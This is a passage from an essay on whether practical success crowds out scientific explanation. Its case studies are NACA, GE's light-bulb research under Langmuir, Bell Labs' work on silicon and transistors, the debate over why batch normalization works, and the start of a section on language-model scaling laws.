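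Some of the criticism was unfair. Tichenor accused NACA, for example, of ignoring ways to control the thin layer of air next to a wing, when it already had a programme on them. But he was partly right about its priorities. In its 1926 annual report, the year Munk left, NACA declared that the main theoretical foundation was complete and that it expected refinements rather than new fundamental ideas. Elton Miller, who led aerodynamics at Langley, conceded privately that very little of its work was fundamental in the usual sense. He argued that it was still scientific, because science need not be aimless. Edward Warner, a former Langley physicist who edited a rival magazine, replied in public that purely scientific research belonged in universities. Vannevar Bush, who later warned in a report that applied research drives out pure, thought well enough of NACA to copy its structure for a wartime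 research committee in 1940.

The jet engine did more lasting damage to NACA's reputation. In 1923 NACA published a study by Edgar Buckingham of the National Bureau of Standards, who calculated that at 250 miles per hour a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller engine. He was right about that speed, but jets become practical at higher speeds. He also assumed that the machinery would be too heavy, although engineers already had the means to make it lighter. Germany flew a jet in 1939 and Britain in 1941, when the United States had barely started developing one.

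NACA defended itself by saying that it had left engines to industry, the armed forces and the Bureau of Standards, and that none of them had asked it to do more. Roland judges NACA no worse than the other American institutions responsible, but notes that it had always claimed to anticipate what aviation would need. He also thinks its famous wind tunnels kept its attention on aerodynamics when engines deserved as much. If so, success in one kind of research drew effort away from another, even in a laboratory that had no products to sell. But this is weak evidence that success delays explanations of techniques already in use, because the jet was a new technique that NACA missed.

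### The four questions

Kutta's first calculation came a year before the Wrights' powered flight, and Prandtl's theory of whole wings about fifteen years after it. NACA took less than ten years to explain why its cowling worked.

Much of the mathematics had existed for decades. In 1877 Rayleigh had used circulation to explain why a spinning tennis ball swerves. Scientists had little reason to apply the idea to wings until somebody flew with them. Lilienthal's gliders prompted Kutta's work, so in this case practical success seems to have led to the explanation.

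There is some direct evidence of crowding out. Ames told Congress in 1927 that young engineers now went straight from university into aviation companies, a difficulty that "the prosperity of the aircraft business has brought about". His research director complained that NACA could not match company and university salaries. But the same boom helped NACA's budget nearly triple between 1925 and 1930, and a private fund set up by the Guggenheim family paid universities to train more aeronautical engineers. One MIT graduate turned down fifty firm offers from industry in 1929 to work at Langley for less money, because he thought it was the best place in the world to learn research. The boom probably drew some good people away from NACA without reducing the total amount of research.

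As Mokyr's account predicts, Langley's engineers returned to the cowling when trial and error stopped giving them clear answers. Their explanation of why it worked led to cowlings with much less drag, and designers relied on it for the faster military aircraft of the Second World War.

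## Company laboratories that studied their own products

Few aircraft manufacturers could have justified the research that NACA did for all of them. Some larger companies did pay for such research while their products were selling well. General Electric (GE) employed a chemist who studied what happens inside a light bulb. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, employed physicists at Bell Laboratories to study how electricity moves through solids.

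### Why light bulbs turned black

In Edison's light bulb, an electric current heats a thin carbon filament in a vacuum until it glows. GE dominated the American market for these bulbs, but by the late 1890s European scientists were inventing more efficient lamps, and GE's rival Westinghouse was investing in the new designs. Invention & Technology's *The Man Who Found The Universe In A Light Bulb* describes how this threat led GE to open a research laboratory in 1900, which was first housed in a barn. Its director, Willis Whitney, was a chemist from MIT.

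The laboratory's first successes came from trial and error. Whitney improved the carbon filament by baking it in a furnace. William Coolidge then spent years heating, hammering and drawing tungsten, a brittle metal with a very high melting point, until he could make it into flexible wire. The table shows how much power a lamp needed for each candle, an old unit of brightness, using figures from FreakTakes' *Irving Langmuir, the General Electric Research Laboratory*.

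| Lamp | Watts per candle |
|---|---|
| Carbon filament, 1880 | about 6 |
| Carbon filament, 1900 | 3.1 |
| Whitney's baked carbon filament | 2.5 |
| Coolidge's tungsten filament | 1 |
| Langmuir's gas-filled lamp | 0.5 |

GE began selling bulbs with Coolidge's wire in 1911. After a few hundred hours of use, a dark deposit on the inside of the glass dimmed them badly. Most experts blamed traces of gas left in the bulb, so they wanted a better vacuum.

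Irving Langmuir had joined the laboratory in 1909 from a teaching job in New Jersey. Whitney told him to look around for a few days and choose his own problem, and he chose tungsten filaments. GE's factory already produced better vacuums than Langmuir had seen at university. According to Suits and Martin in *Irving Langmuir*, he did not know how to improve on them, so he let gases into the bulb instead to see what each one did.

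He found that a hot filament seemed to give off 7,000 times its own volume of gas, far more than the wire could have contained. The gas came from water vapour that seeped out of the glass and broke apart when it touched the filament. Water vapour could shorten a lamp's life, but the other gases usually left in a bulb made no difference. The tungsten was evaporating and condensing on the glass, and would have done so even in a perfect vacuum.

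Filling the bulb with nitrogen at atmospheric pressure cut the evaporation about a hundredfold, because many tungsten atoms hit nitrogen molecules and bounced back to the filament. But the nitrogen also carried heat away, so the lamp wasted power. Langmuir knew from his doctoral research that a hot wire loses heat to a gas mainly by conduction through a thin layer around it. For a thin wire, this loss hardly depends on the wire's width, whereas the light increases with its surface area. A thicker filament would therefore give more light for the heat it lost. But a thick wire draws too much current for an ordinary lamp, so Langmuir wound thin wire into a tight coil, which loses heat to the gas much as a single thick wire would.

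The gas-filled lamp used half as much power as Coolidge's lamp for the same light, and GE's patents on it restored the company's hold on the market. Coolidge had made tungsten flexible without a theory, but more trial and error with vacuum pumps would never have stopped the bulbs from blackening.

Langmuir's lamp research addressed a known fault in a product that GE urgently wanted to improve. His notebooks from 1909–10 also show him asking production staff for advice and dealing with the patent department. Yet when he won the Nobel prize in chemistry, Science News' *Nobel Prize in Chemistry Is Awarded Dr. Langmuir* (1932) called the lamp a by-product of his "pure science" experiments. Langmuir encouraged this view by writing that he had begun without any applications in mind, which may be true of his motives.

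### From the lamp to surface chemistry

Langmuir noticed that a very hot filament in hydrogen lost heat much faster than his theory predicted. He concluded that the filament was splitting hydrogen molecules into single atoms, which takes energy. Some of these atoms stuck to the cold glass, and according to the Nobel Prize's *Irving Langmuir*, they formed a layer only one atom thick.

Chemists had supposed that a gas clings to a surface in a fairly thick sheath that thins out with distance. Langmuir argued that the forces involved reach only about as far as a chemical bond, so a surface can hold one layer firmly and no more. Each molecule that lands on it stays for a while and then evaporates. This gives a simple formula. Let θ be the fraction of the surface that is already full and p the pressure of the gas. New molecules stick at a rate proportional to p × (1 − θ), since they need an empty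 place, and molecules leave at a rate proportional to θ. When the two rates are equal:

θ = Kp / (1 + Kp)

K is large if molecules stay on the surface for a long time. The surface is half full when Kp = 1. Raising the pressure ninefold from there fills 90% of it, and further increases add very little. Langmuir used the same picture to explain how a solid catalyst speeds up a reaction between gases. The reaction takes place in the single layer, so its speed depends on which molecules occupy the surface.

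Another discovery came from a lamp that worked better than the accepted theory of hot filaments predicted. Under that theory, electrons should have leaked across the gap between the two legs of a hairpin-shaped filament, producing a current of many amperes. In GE's lamps the leak was only a few thousandths of an ampere. Nobody needed to fix this, but Langmuir thought it "a peculiar fact that should be investigated", and within days he had found the reason. Electrons already in the gap repel those leaving the filament. The current that can cross is proportional to the voltage raised to the power 3/2, so doubling the voltage multiplies the current by about 2.8. GE's engineers used this relationship to design powerful vacuum tubes for radio transmitters.

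GE could not keep all the benefit. It spent years fighting for a patent on high-vacuum tubes and lost in the Supreme Court in 1931. Suits and Martin think the case shows how hard it is to patent something so close to a law of nature.

### Vacuum tubes and crystal detectors

The success of vacuum tubes displaced another device that nobody could explain. Early radio sets detected signals with a crystal detector, a piece of silicon or a similar mineral touched by a fine wire called a cat's whisker. Current could flow between the wire and the crystal in only one direction, which turned the rapid oscillation of a radio wave into a signal that headphones could reproduce. Greenleaf Whittier Pickard patented a silicon detector in 1906. The operator had to search the crystal for a spot that worked, and a spot a thousandth of an inch away might pass current the other way or not at all.

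Tubes were far more reliable than crystal detectors. Riordan and Hoddeson report in *The origins of the pn junction* that tubes displaced crystals during the 1920s, and that by the mid-1930s ordinary radio shops rarely stocked a crystal detector. The physicist Frederick Seitz recalled that many tube experts considered work on crystals "close to disreputable".

In the mid-1930s George Southworth of Bell Labs was trying to detect radio waves only about ten centimetres long. Vacuum tubes failed because electrons took too long to cross them. Southworth bought a few old crystal detectors at a second-hand radio market in Manhattan and spent almost an hour finding a good spot on one, which then picked up the waves.

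His colleague Russell Ohl then tested more than a hundred materials and found that silicon was the most sensitive. Ohl had studied crystal structure in the free time he gained when the Depression cut Bell Labs to a four-day week. He suspected that impurities made silicon erratic, so in 1937 he bought some that was more than 99% pure and tried to melt it in his basement workshop. Two Bell Labs metallurgists, Jack Scaff and Henry Theuerer, later made better ingots in an electric furnace.

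One rod cut from these ingots gave such inconsistent readings that a physicist sent it back. In February 1940 Ohl noticed that its behaviour changed when he switched on a lamp. On 6 March he showed Mervin Kelly, the director of research, that shining a torch on the rod made the voltmeter jump to almost half a volt. Walter Brattain, one of the physicists present, had never seen even a tenth of that voltage from any other light-sensitive cell and wondered whether it was a practical joke.

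The ingot had cooled slowly, which let its impurities separate. Impurities such as boron leave silicon short of electrons, while phosphorus gives it extra ones. The technician had happened to cut the rod across the boundary between the two kinds of silicon, now called a pn junction. Electrons can cross it easily in only one direction. The discovery also explained the old detectors, whose behaviour varied across the surface of the crystal because the impurities did.

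Radar made this research urgent. Kelly had spent large sums trying to develop small, fast tubes for detecting radar echoes, but gave up when silicon looked more promising. During the war, American and British laboratories shared samples and results, and Seitz's group worked with du Pont to make silicon that was 99.999% pure. But Kelly forbade any mention of the pn junction outside Bell Labs, so Ohl had to cut the junctions out of his ingots before sending silicon to Britain. Bell applied for patents in 1941, and the information stayed classified until 1946, so people outside the company may have thought the question was still open when Bell had already answered it.

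AT&T had another reason to study solids. The Computer History Museum's *Who Invented the Transistor?* reports that by the late 1930s its engineers knew tubes were too unreliable and used too much power to handle the expected growth in telephone calls. In 1945 Kelly put William Shockley in charge of a group to study solids. Shockley's first design for a semiconductor amplifier did not work. The museum's *1947* reports that the theorist John Bardeen suggested electrons on the surface were interfering. In December 1947 he and Brattain built the first transistor, using germanium. Shockley invented a version based on pn junctions the following month, though making one well took another three years.

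### What made the research pay

Arrow and Nelson expected firms to spend too little on this kind of research because competitors can use the results. GE and AT&T had less to fear from competitors than most firms. GE made so many of the country's lamps that even a small improvement was valuable to it, and patents kept rivals from copying the gas-filled lamp. AT&T was a regulated monopoly. Its local telephone companies paid it a fee that helped fund Bell Labs, and regulators let them include the fee in the costs used to set telephone rates. Whatever AT&T's scientists learned about sending signals was also used throughout the company's own network.

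But a dominant position alone does not lead a company to study its own products. GE opened its laboratory because it was in danger of losing its lead, and AT&T studied semiconductors because it expected vacuum tubes to prove inadequate. Both companies could also wait for results. Langmuir experimented at GE for about three years before he had a better lamp.

Freedom to publish helped attract good scientists. Whitney made his staff keep detailed notebooks for use in patent disputes, but he also invited outside speakers and encouraged publication. Langmuir had published only one paper between his 1906 doctoral thesis and his first GE paper in 1911. He then averaged about five a year, and said he had more academic freedom at GE than at any university. He had taught a heavy course load before he moved, so going to industry increased the amount of basic research he did.

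Famous laboratories are a biased sample. Xerox's researchers invented the graphical user interface, the system of windows and icons now used on most computers, but Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from it.

### The 1956 settlement and the 1984 break-up

In 1949 the US government sued AT&T to make it give up its manufacturing company, Western Electric. AT&T began licensing the transistor in 1952, while the suit was pending, although the Computer History Museum's *Inventing the Transistor* attributes the licensing to AT&T's hope of benefiting from other companies' improvements. A 1956 consent decree settled the suit. It let AT&T keep Western Electric and Bell Labs, but required it to stay out of almost every business except regulated communications and to license its existing patents to other American firms, mostly without charge.

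The decree greatly weakened AT&T's patents and left the company little prospect of large profits from discoveries outside telephones. Bell Labs still kept doing basic research for decades. In 1965 two of its radio astronomers reported detecting faint radiation left over from the early universe. The continued research suggests that secure income from telephone customers mattered more to Bell Labs than patents did. AT&T may also have valued the laboratory's reputation when it had to defend its monopoly to politicians and regulators.

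A second antitrust suit ended that arrangement. On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional firms that shared a research organisation. AT&T kept Bell Labs but lost the fees from local service. It could now sell computers, and it had to compete for long-distance calls. Its managers tied research more closely to products, but only gradually. In 1985 physicists at Bell Labs used lasers to cool atoms almost to absolute zero, work that later earned one of them a share of a Nobel prize.

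### Fewer papers from American companies

Other companies besides AT&T also pulled back. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi matched 4,608 publicly traded American companies to their patents and to 452,297 scientific papers published between 1980 and 2006. All of the companies did some R&D and held at least one patent. Over the period, the average number of papers per publishing company fell by about 60%, while the average number of patents roughly doubled.

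Part of the fall came from new companies that published little. To remove this effect, Arora and colleagues compared each company with its own past. Companies already publishing in the early 1980s reduced their output by about 25% per decade, from roughly 19 papers a year to 14. Their papers in the most influential quarter of journals fell by at least a third, while those in the least influential quarter hardly changed. IBM published 594 papers in 1981, 1,212 in 1992 and 602 in 2006, when it took out more than four times as many patents as in 1992.

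Companies might have cut back because research had become more expensive or because it had become less valuable to them. To distinguish these explanations, the study looks at what a company's past research was worth. If new research had simply become more expensive, existing expertise should have gained value, much as old houses do when building costs rise, but it lost value. Among the established publishers, each paper was associated with about $900,000 of stock-market value in the 1980s and about $295,000 by the end of the 1990s. Takeover prices showed a similar pattern. These are correlations, and a company's share price depends on many other things, but they favour the explanation that research had become less valuable to companies.

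Science seems to have remained useful to companies, since their patents cited scientific papers at least as often as before. Arora and colleagues suggest that companies could now get their science elsewhere, by licensing inventions from universities or buying start-ups. Other possible causes they mention are stronger competition, impatient investors and narrower product ranges. An earlier draft by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi linked the decline to globalisation and narrower product ranges, but the published version leaves the cause open. In other work, the three argue that universities and small firms cannot fully replace the large laboratories, which brought many disciplines together on one problem.

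The main objection to the study is that companies may have kept doing science but published less of it. In 1989, for example, IBM began requiring scientists to earn a quarter to a half of their reward "points" through patents, which left them less time to write papers. Arora and colleagues reply that a more secretive company would hold back applied results first, whereas the biggest fall was in papers for leading journals, which are probably more basic. They add that companies buying other firms should still have paid for scientific skill, even if they planned to keep the results secret. This second reply would be weaker if start-ups had also become more secretive, because the number of papers they published would no longer show which of them had the skill.

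Spending figures include research that companies keep secret. Data from the National Science Foundation show that basic and applied research fell from 28% of American companies' research and development spending in 1985 to 21% in 2009. Total business spending on research grew slowly after inflation, so companies moved towards development without abandoning research. None of this shows that successful products caused the change, and the papers counted cover all kinds of science, not only explanations of what a company sold. The data also end before today's AI companies and their laboratories grew.

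### The four questions

Langmuir explained in 1913 why light bulbs blackened, about two years after Coolidge's bulbs went on sale. For silicon detectors, the comparable gap was 34 years, from Pickard's patent to Ohl's work on a silicon rod.

Langmuir needed tungsten wire and a good vacuum for his research, and GE had both. Explaining the crystal detector required fairly pure silicon and a quantum theory of how solids conduct electricity, which physicists worked out only around 1931. The success of vacuum tubes can therefore account for perhaps ten years of the delay in explaining the detector.

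There is some evidence of crowding out during those years, since Bell Labs paid for expensive work on tubes while Ohl was melting silicon in his basement. However, the success of tubes, rather than of the crystal detector itself, drew attention away from the detector, whose popularity had not produced an explanation before tubes arrived. GE's lamps had the opposite effect, because their sales paid for Langmuir's research and their odd behavior gave him problems to work on.

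A fault in light bulbs led researchers to re-examine what happens inside them, and the failure of vacuum tubes at short wavelengths led to new research on how crystals detect radio waves. Both cases fit Mokyr's account. They also support his claim that explanations make further improvement easier. Once manufacturers could control the impurities in silicon, they could make detectors that behaved alike, and the transistors that followed replaced vacuum tubes in most radios, telephone exchanges and computers.

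## Batch normalization and the dispute over alchemy in machine learning

Batch normalization is a step that engineers add between the layers of a neural network. Unlike the light bulbs Langmuir studied, it had no visible fault to prompt research. Two Google researchers published it in 2015. It made networks train several times faster, and within three years most of the field used it by default. The researchers also explained why it worked, but their explanation was probably wrong.

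### What the technique does

A computer trains a network on small batches of examples. Each unit in a layer produces one number for each example. Batch normalization takes a unit's numbers for the whole batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

normalized value = (x − mean) / √(variance + ε)

output = γ × normalized value + β

The constant ε is tiny and only prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β during training, along with its weights.

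Suppose a unit produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four images. The mean is 5. The squared distances from the mean are 9, 1, 1 and 9, so the variance is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24. The normalized values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the original values worked better, the network could recover them by learning a γ of about 2.24 and a β of 5.

If the unit's weights were ten times as large, it would produce 20, 40, 60 and 80, which normalize to the same four values. Large weights therefore cannot make the signal grow out of control as it passes from layer to layer. But normalization also makes an image's result depend on the rest of its batch. The image that scored 8 normalizes to 1.34 here, but would normalize to −1.34 alongside images that scored 10, 12 and 14. After training, engineers replace the batch's mean and variance with fixed averages, so that each image always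 produces the same result.

### The speed-up and its explanation

In *Batch Normalization* (2015), Ioffe and Szegedy added the technique to Inception, a Google network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. They counted how many training steps the modified network needed to match the original's best accuracy.

| Network | Steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
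| With batch normalization | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Also with a learning rate 5 times as high and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| Also with a learning rate 30 times as high and other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. Ioffe and Szegedy's headline figure, 14 times fewer steps, comes from the third row, for which they also shuffled the examples more thoroughly and weakened or removed several older safeguards. Batch normalization alone slightly more than doubled the speed. It still deserves much of the credit for the rest of the speedup, because when they gave the original network the same fivefold increase in the learning rate, its weights grew until the computer could no longer represent them.

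Ioffe and Szegedy reasoned that each layer learns from the output of earlier layers, whose weights are also changing, so it must keep readjusting to changing inputs. They called this change in inputs "internal covariate shift" and argued that batch normalization speeds up training by reducing it.

Ioffe and Szegedy's direct evidence came from a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits. They plotted the inputs to one typical unit during training, and these drifted much less with batch normalization than without it. The network also learned faster, but the experiment does not show that steadier inputs were the reason.

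### The charge of alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, received an award for a ten-year-old paper at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy because researchers used many tricks that worked, including batch normalization, without understanding why. Alchemists had also made useful discoveries, and Rahimi thought alchemy was good enough for sharing photographs but not for systems that affect health care or public debate.

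In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht asked for "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories", meaning controlled experiments like those physicists run on complicated systems. They did not want anyone to invent less. They also admired batch normalization, but Rahimi had been nervous and left out the sentence saying so in his talk.

Their best technical argument was that the parts of deep learning had become entangled. Researchers adjust a network until the usual training method can train it, so the two end up fitted to each other. Improving one part without understanding the others can then make the whole system worse. For example, a training method that reduces error on the training data faster can do worse on new data.

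One of their examples of the methods' fragility turned out to be weak. A change in how software rounded numbers had ruined somebody's training run, but the cause was an ordinary bug. The software had rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1 and then divided by zero. They said that in two other cases, changing the order in which a computer added numbers gave a very different result.

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook and had helped develop neural networks for image recognition, called the charge insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He wrote that inventions have "almost always" come before the theory that explains them, citing the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane. He argued that theorists prefer simple problems and will take up a complex one only if it has practical importance. He therefore compared blaming engineers for the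 missing theory to "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot", who later developed a theory of heat engines.

Carnot's interest in the steam engine is good evidence for LeCun's claim that invention usually comes before theory. The aeroplane is a weaker example, because Kutta calculated lift before the Wrights' powered flight, although gliders had prompted his work. Even if invention usually comes first, the theory may still take longer than necessary to follow.

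LeCun also argued that such criticism was dangerous. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, he said, in favor of methods that came with proofs, because nobody could prove that training a neural network would succeed, even though it often did. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. If he is right, the demand for an explanation once held back a technique that worked, which is the reverse of success holding back an explanation. LeCun had a stake in the argument, since his own work was among what the field had neglected. Slow computers and small datasets had also held neural networks back. Still, reviewers who insist on a proof can reject a good method. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) offers a narrower defense of the theorists, arguing that someone who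 wants to understand the terrain, and not just find the keys, has good reason to start where the light is and work outwards.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded that alchemical methods were important because they saved time and fixed immediate problems. He thought the trouble was teaching rather than a lack of theory, and that mathematics for its own sake would not help. In his view, people like LeCun had developed a feel for what would work by running many experiments, but newcomers saw only magic because researchers described whole models instead of their small parts. Rahimi wanted the experts to pass on what they knew as "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun had told him to fix the problem himself, and Rahimi replied that he had tried with a small group and found the task overwhelming.

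Rahimi and LeCun agreed that engineers should keep using methods they could not explain, and that it would be good to understand those methods better. They disagreed about whether researchers needed to be urged to seek that understanding. LeCun expected important techniques to attract theorists, and was already organising workshops to bring them together with people who built networks. Rahimi thought too few people were trying to explain why the methods worked.

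### Testing the explanation

Five months after the speech, four researchers at MIT published the kind of simple experiment that Rahimi had asked for. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018) cites the speech and thanks Rahimi and Recht for comments.

They trained three versions of a small image-recognition network: one plain, one with batch normalization, and one with batch normalization followed by random noise. The noise shifted and stretched each unit's values by amounts that changed at every training step, which put back the instability that batch normalization was supposed to remove. If Ioffe and Szegedy were right, the third network should have lost most of its advantage over the plain one. Instead it trained much better than the plain network and almost as well as the second, even though the inputs to its layers were less stable than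 the plain network's. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all.

Because the mean and variance of the inputs may be the wrong things to measure, Santurkar and colleagues also tried another measure. At each step, training calculates a gradient for every layer, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error fastest. They calculated a layer's gradient, updated all the earlier layers, and calculated it again. A large difference would mean that updating the earlier layers had changed the adjustment this layer needed. The difference was about as large in networks with batch normalization as in plain ones, and sometimes larger. In a simplified 25-layer network, the two gradients were almost identical without batch normalization and nearly unrelated with it, yet the normalized version trained far better.

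Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization works by making the "loss landscape" smoother. Each position in this landscape is a set of weights, and the height of the ground is the network's error. Each training step uses the local slope, or gradient, to move downhill. On rough ground the slope can change abruptly, so only short steps are safe. Early in training, the gradient changed nearly a hundred times less along a step when the network had batch normalization. That would explain why networks with batch normalization can be trained at much higher learning rates, which make the steps longer.

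They also proved a result about a single normalized layer. Adding 1 to each of the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, or doubling them all, leaves the normalized values unchanged. Neither change can affect the error, so the gradient loses the parts that would shift the values together or stretch them. With σ for the standard deviation of the batch:

(gradient with batch normalization)² ≤ (γ² / σ²) × [(gradient without it)² − shift part − stretch part]

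In the example, σ² is 5, so when γ is 1 the squared gradient is at most a fifth of what it was, even before the subtractions. If the network learns a γ equal to σ, that fraction becomes 1, but the subtractions still apply.

The case against internal covariate shift is stronger than the case for smoothness. Santurkar and colleagues also replaced the standard deviation in batch normalization with other measures of size, such as the average absolute value. The networks trained about as well as with batch normalization and their loss landscapes were about as smooth, even though their layers' inputs shifted more than those of a network without normalization. This fits the smoothness explanation, but nobody had smoothed the landscape without changing anything else to see whether training sped up. The networks were small, and the team left out ResNets, a popular design with shortcuts between layers,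 because the shortcuts seem to bring some of the same benefits. They also left open why batch normalization improves accuracy on new images.

Other explanations remain possible, and several could be true at once. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that the technique helps by separating the length of a unit's weights from their direction, so that training can adjust each independently. Other researchers have proposed that it adjusts the learning rate automatically or makes a network less sensitive to its starting weights.

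### Engineers move on

Meanwhile, engineers were adopting other normalizers. Language models use a design called the transformer, which usually has layer normalization, introduced in 2016. It computes the mean and variance of the numbers inside the network for one word or word fragment, without using the rest of the batch. This avoids a weakness of batch normalization, which can become unstable when batches are small. Many later language models, including LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek, use RMSNorm instead, which does not subtract the mean. It divides each number by the square root of the average squared value. For 2, 4, 6 and 8, that divisor is about 5.48, and the results are 0.37, 0.73, 1.10 and 1.46.

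In *Transformers without Normalization* (2025), Zhu, Chen, LeCun and colleagues asked whether a transformer needs a normalizer at all. They plotted the outputs of layer normalization against its inputs in trained networks, and in the deeper layers they found an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the values lay on the nearly straight middle part, while the few extreme ones were squashed. They then replaced each normalizer with a function of that shape, tanh(αx), in which the network learns α. This function handles each number separately, without calculating a mean or a variance.

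The replacement matched RMSNorm's average score on 15 tests in language models of all four sizes tried, the largest with 70 billion weights. Removing the squashing and keeping only α made training collapse in an image network. In language models, the starting value of α needed careful tuning. In early experiments, the function worked poorly as a replacement for batch normalization in ResNets, so the finding applies mainly to transformers.

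Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, changed one property of the function at a time. Accuracy fell if the output was well off centre, had no upper and lower limits, was flat near zero, or rose and then fell. They used these results to search for a better function and found one that reached 82.8% on a standard image test, against 82.3% for layer normalization. The new function fitted the training data less closely, so the gain came from handling new data better. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) links this kind of benefit to the limits on extreme values and treats it as dependent on training conditions. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026), a network instead starts with ordinary normalizers and gradually replaces some of them with fixed rescalings that it has learned.

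A transformer can evidently train well without anyone fixing the mean and variance of its signals, so an explanation that depends on fixing them must be incomplete. Limiting extreme values looks more important. Engineers could have discovered this earlier, but Zhu and colleagues point out that designers of new kinds of network almost always kept the normalizers, even when they replaced other major parts, because they believed networks needed them. Internal covariate shift has also persisted as an explanation. Chen and colleagues still suggest, seven years after the noise experiment, that keeping a function centred on zero "could reduce internal covariate shifts".

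### What reviewers reward

The noise experiment needed only a small network and a standard set of images, so a university group could have run it in 2015. Nobody published such a test for three years, possibly because reviewers gave little credit for that kind of work.

The machine-learning researcher D. Sculley and three colleagues, including Rahimi, argued in 2018 that experimental care had not kept up with the pace of new results, and that this had sometimes slowed progress. Researchers usually had to beat the best published score to get a paper accepted. An experiment on why an existing method works produces no new best score, so an ambitious student had good reason to work on something else.

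*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) used internal covariate shift as its first example of speculation presented as explanation. Ioffe and Szegedy had never said how to measure the shift, so the claim was too vague to be true or false. Later papers still described it as well known. Lipton and Steinhardt thought that good results had encouraged the attitude that "strong results excuse weak arguments". Reviewers might accept a flawed paper with strong results because rejecting it would not guarantee that anyone fixed the flaws. The field had also grown so fast since about 2012 that it was short of experienced reviewers.

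They also complained that authors often changed several things at once and did not test which one had helped. In one case, other researchers found that a series of supposedly better language models owed their gains to more careful tuning of the settings, and that a design from 1997 beat them all when it was tuned equally well.

Lipton and Steinhardt called their account of the causes speculation and gave no figures for it. They also reported a good objection to insisting that each technique be tested separately. The 2012 paper that started the boom in deep learning combined several techniques without such tests, and some later proved unnecessary. But the results were so important, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for the tests might have done the field more harm than good. Lipton and Steinhardt answered that such checks often take only a few extra days, and that careful experiments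 on how networks behave had helped make deep learning successful.

Competition for scores also has advantages. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how researchers may do anything with the training data and are then ranked on separate test data. Nobody has to believe a competitor's theory, so batch normalization could win on its results even though its explanation was poor. Lipton later softened the criticism. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook he co-wrote, concludes that internal covariate shift seems not to be a valid explanation, but adds that it deserves no more blame than thousands of similarly vague claims made every year.

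Conferences have changed some of their rules. A 2018 NIPS workshop, *Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning*, invited papers on bad habits in the field. In 2019 the conference introduced a checklist for authors and encouraged them to share their code, and it later opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks. The main association for language-processing research now warns its reviewers that a record score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution. In 2022, critics still complained that the big general conferences had no guidelines for judging purely scientific work. Most of these reforms do more to help readers check whether a result is real than to reward researchers for explaining it.

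Even measuring results has become harder. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes the testing of generative AI as in crisis, because people can ask these systems almost anything and there is often no single right answer to compare with.

### The four questions

Batch normalization came with an explanation for its success, but that explanation failed its first thorough test three years later. More than eleven years after the technique appeared, researchers still do not agree on why it works.

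Researchers had the means to test the explanation from the start, though a complete theory would probably have required a better understanding of training in general than anyone had.

The argument that reviewers rewarded new scores at the expense of explanations describes a kind of crowding out. It is plausible but rests on the experience of a few insiders. The evidence for neglect is stronger. Engineers had a technique that worked and an explanation that sounded right, so they had little reason to look further, as Mokyr's account suggests.

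A speech helped reopen the question while batch normalization was still working well. The MIT team chose to study it partly because almost everyone used it, as LeCun would have predicted. On the panel in CBMM's *Is the theory of Deep Learning relevant to applications?* (2020), the MIT scientist Tomaso Poggio used the history of electricity as a metaphor for what may happen with machine learning, though he denied that deep networks compare with electricity itself. People used electricity for telegraphs and motors for some 60 years before Maxwell's theory led to much more. The study of normalization has produced nothing like that. Engineers adopted layer normalization without waiting for the smoothness explanation, and Lorenzo Rosasco, who works on learning theory, told the same panel he was not sure that current theory was useful for deep learning. The clearest practical gain so far is the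 half a percentage point that Chen and colleagues achieved through controlled experiments and a search, without a general theory.

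## How scaling laws and hyperparameter theory came to be used in industry

Researchers could test the explanation of batch normalization on a small network, but a company can usually afford to train a language model with hundreds of billions of weights only once. It has to choose the model's size, the amount of text and settings such as the learning rate beforehand, and a poor choice wastes the whole run. Companies therefore paid for research into how these choices affect the result. This is the best evidence from AI against the idea that success suppresses understanding, although most of the research aimed to predict results rather than explain them.

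### The scaling law

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers calculate the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then averaging over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 13.5% would have a loss of 2.

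A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts the loss from the model's size, its data and the computing power used. At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this one:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The other letters on the right are constants that come from the fit.

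- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so even the best possible model has some loss.
- A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, however well the model is trained.
- B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps.

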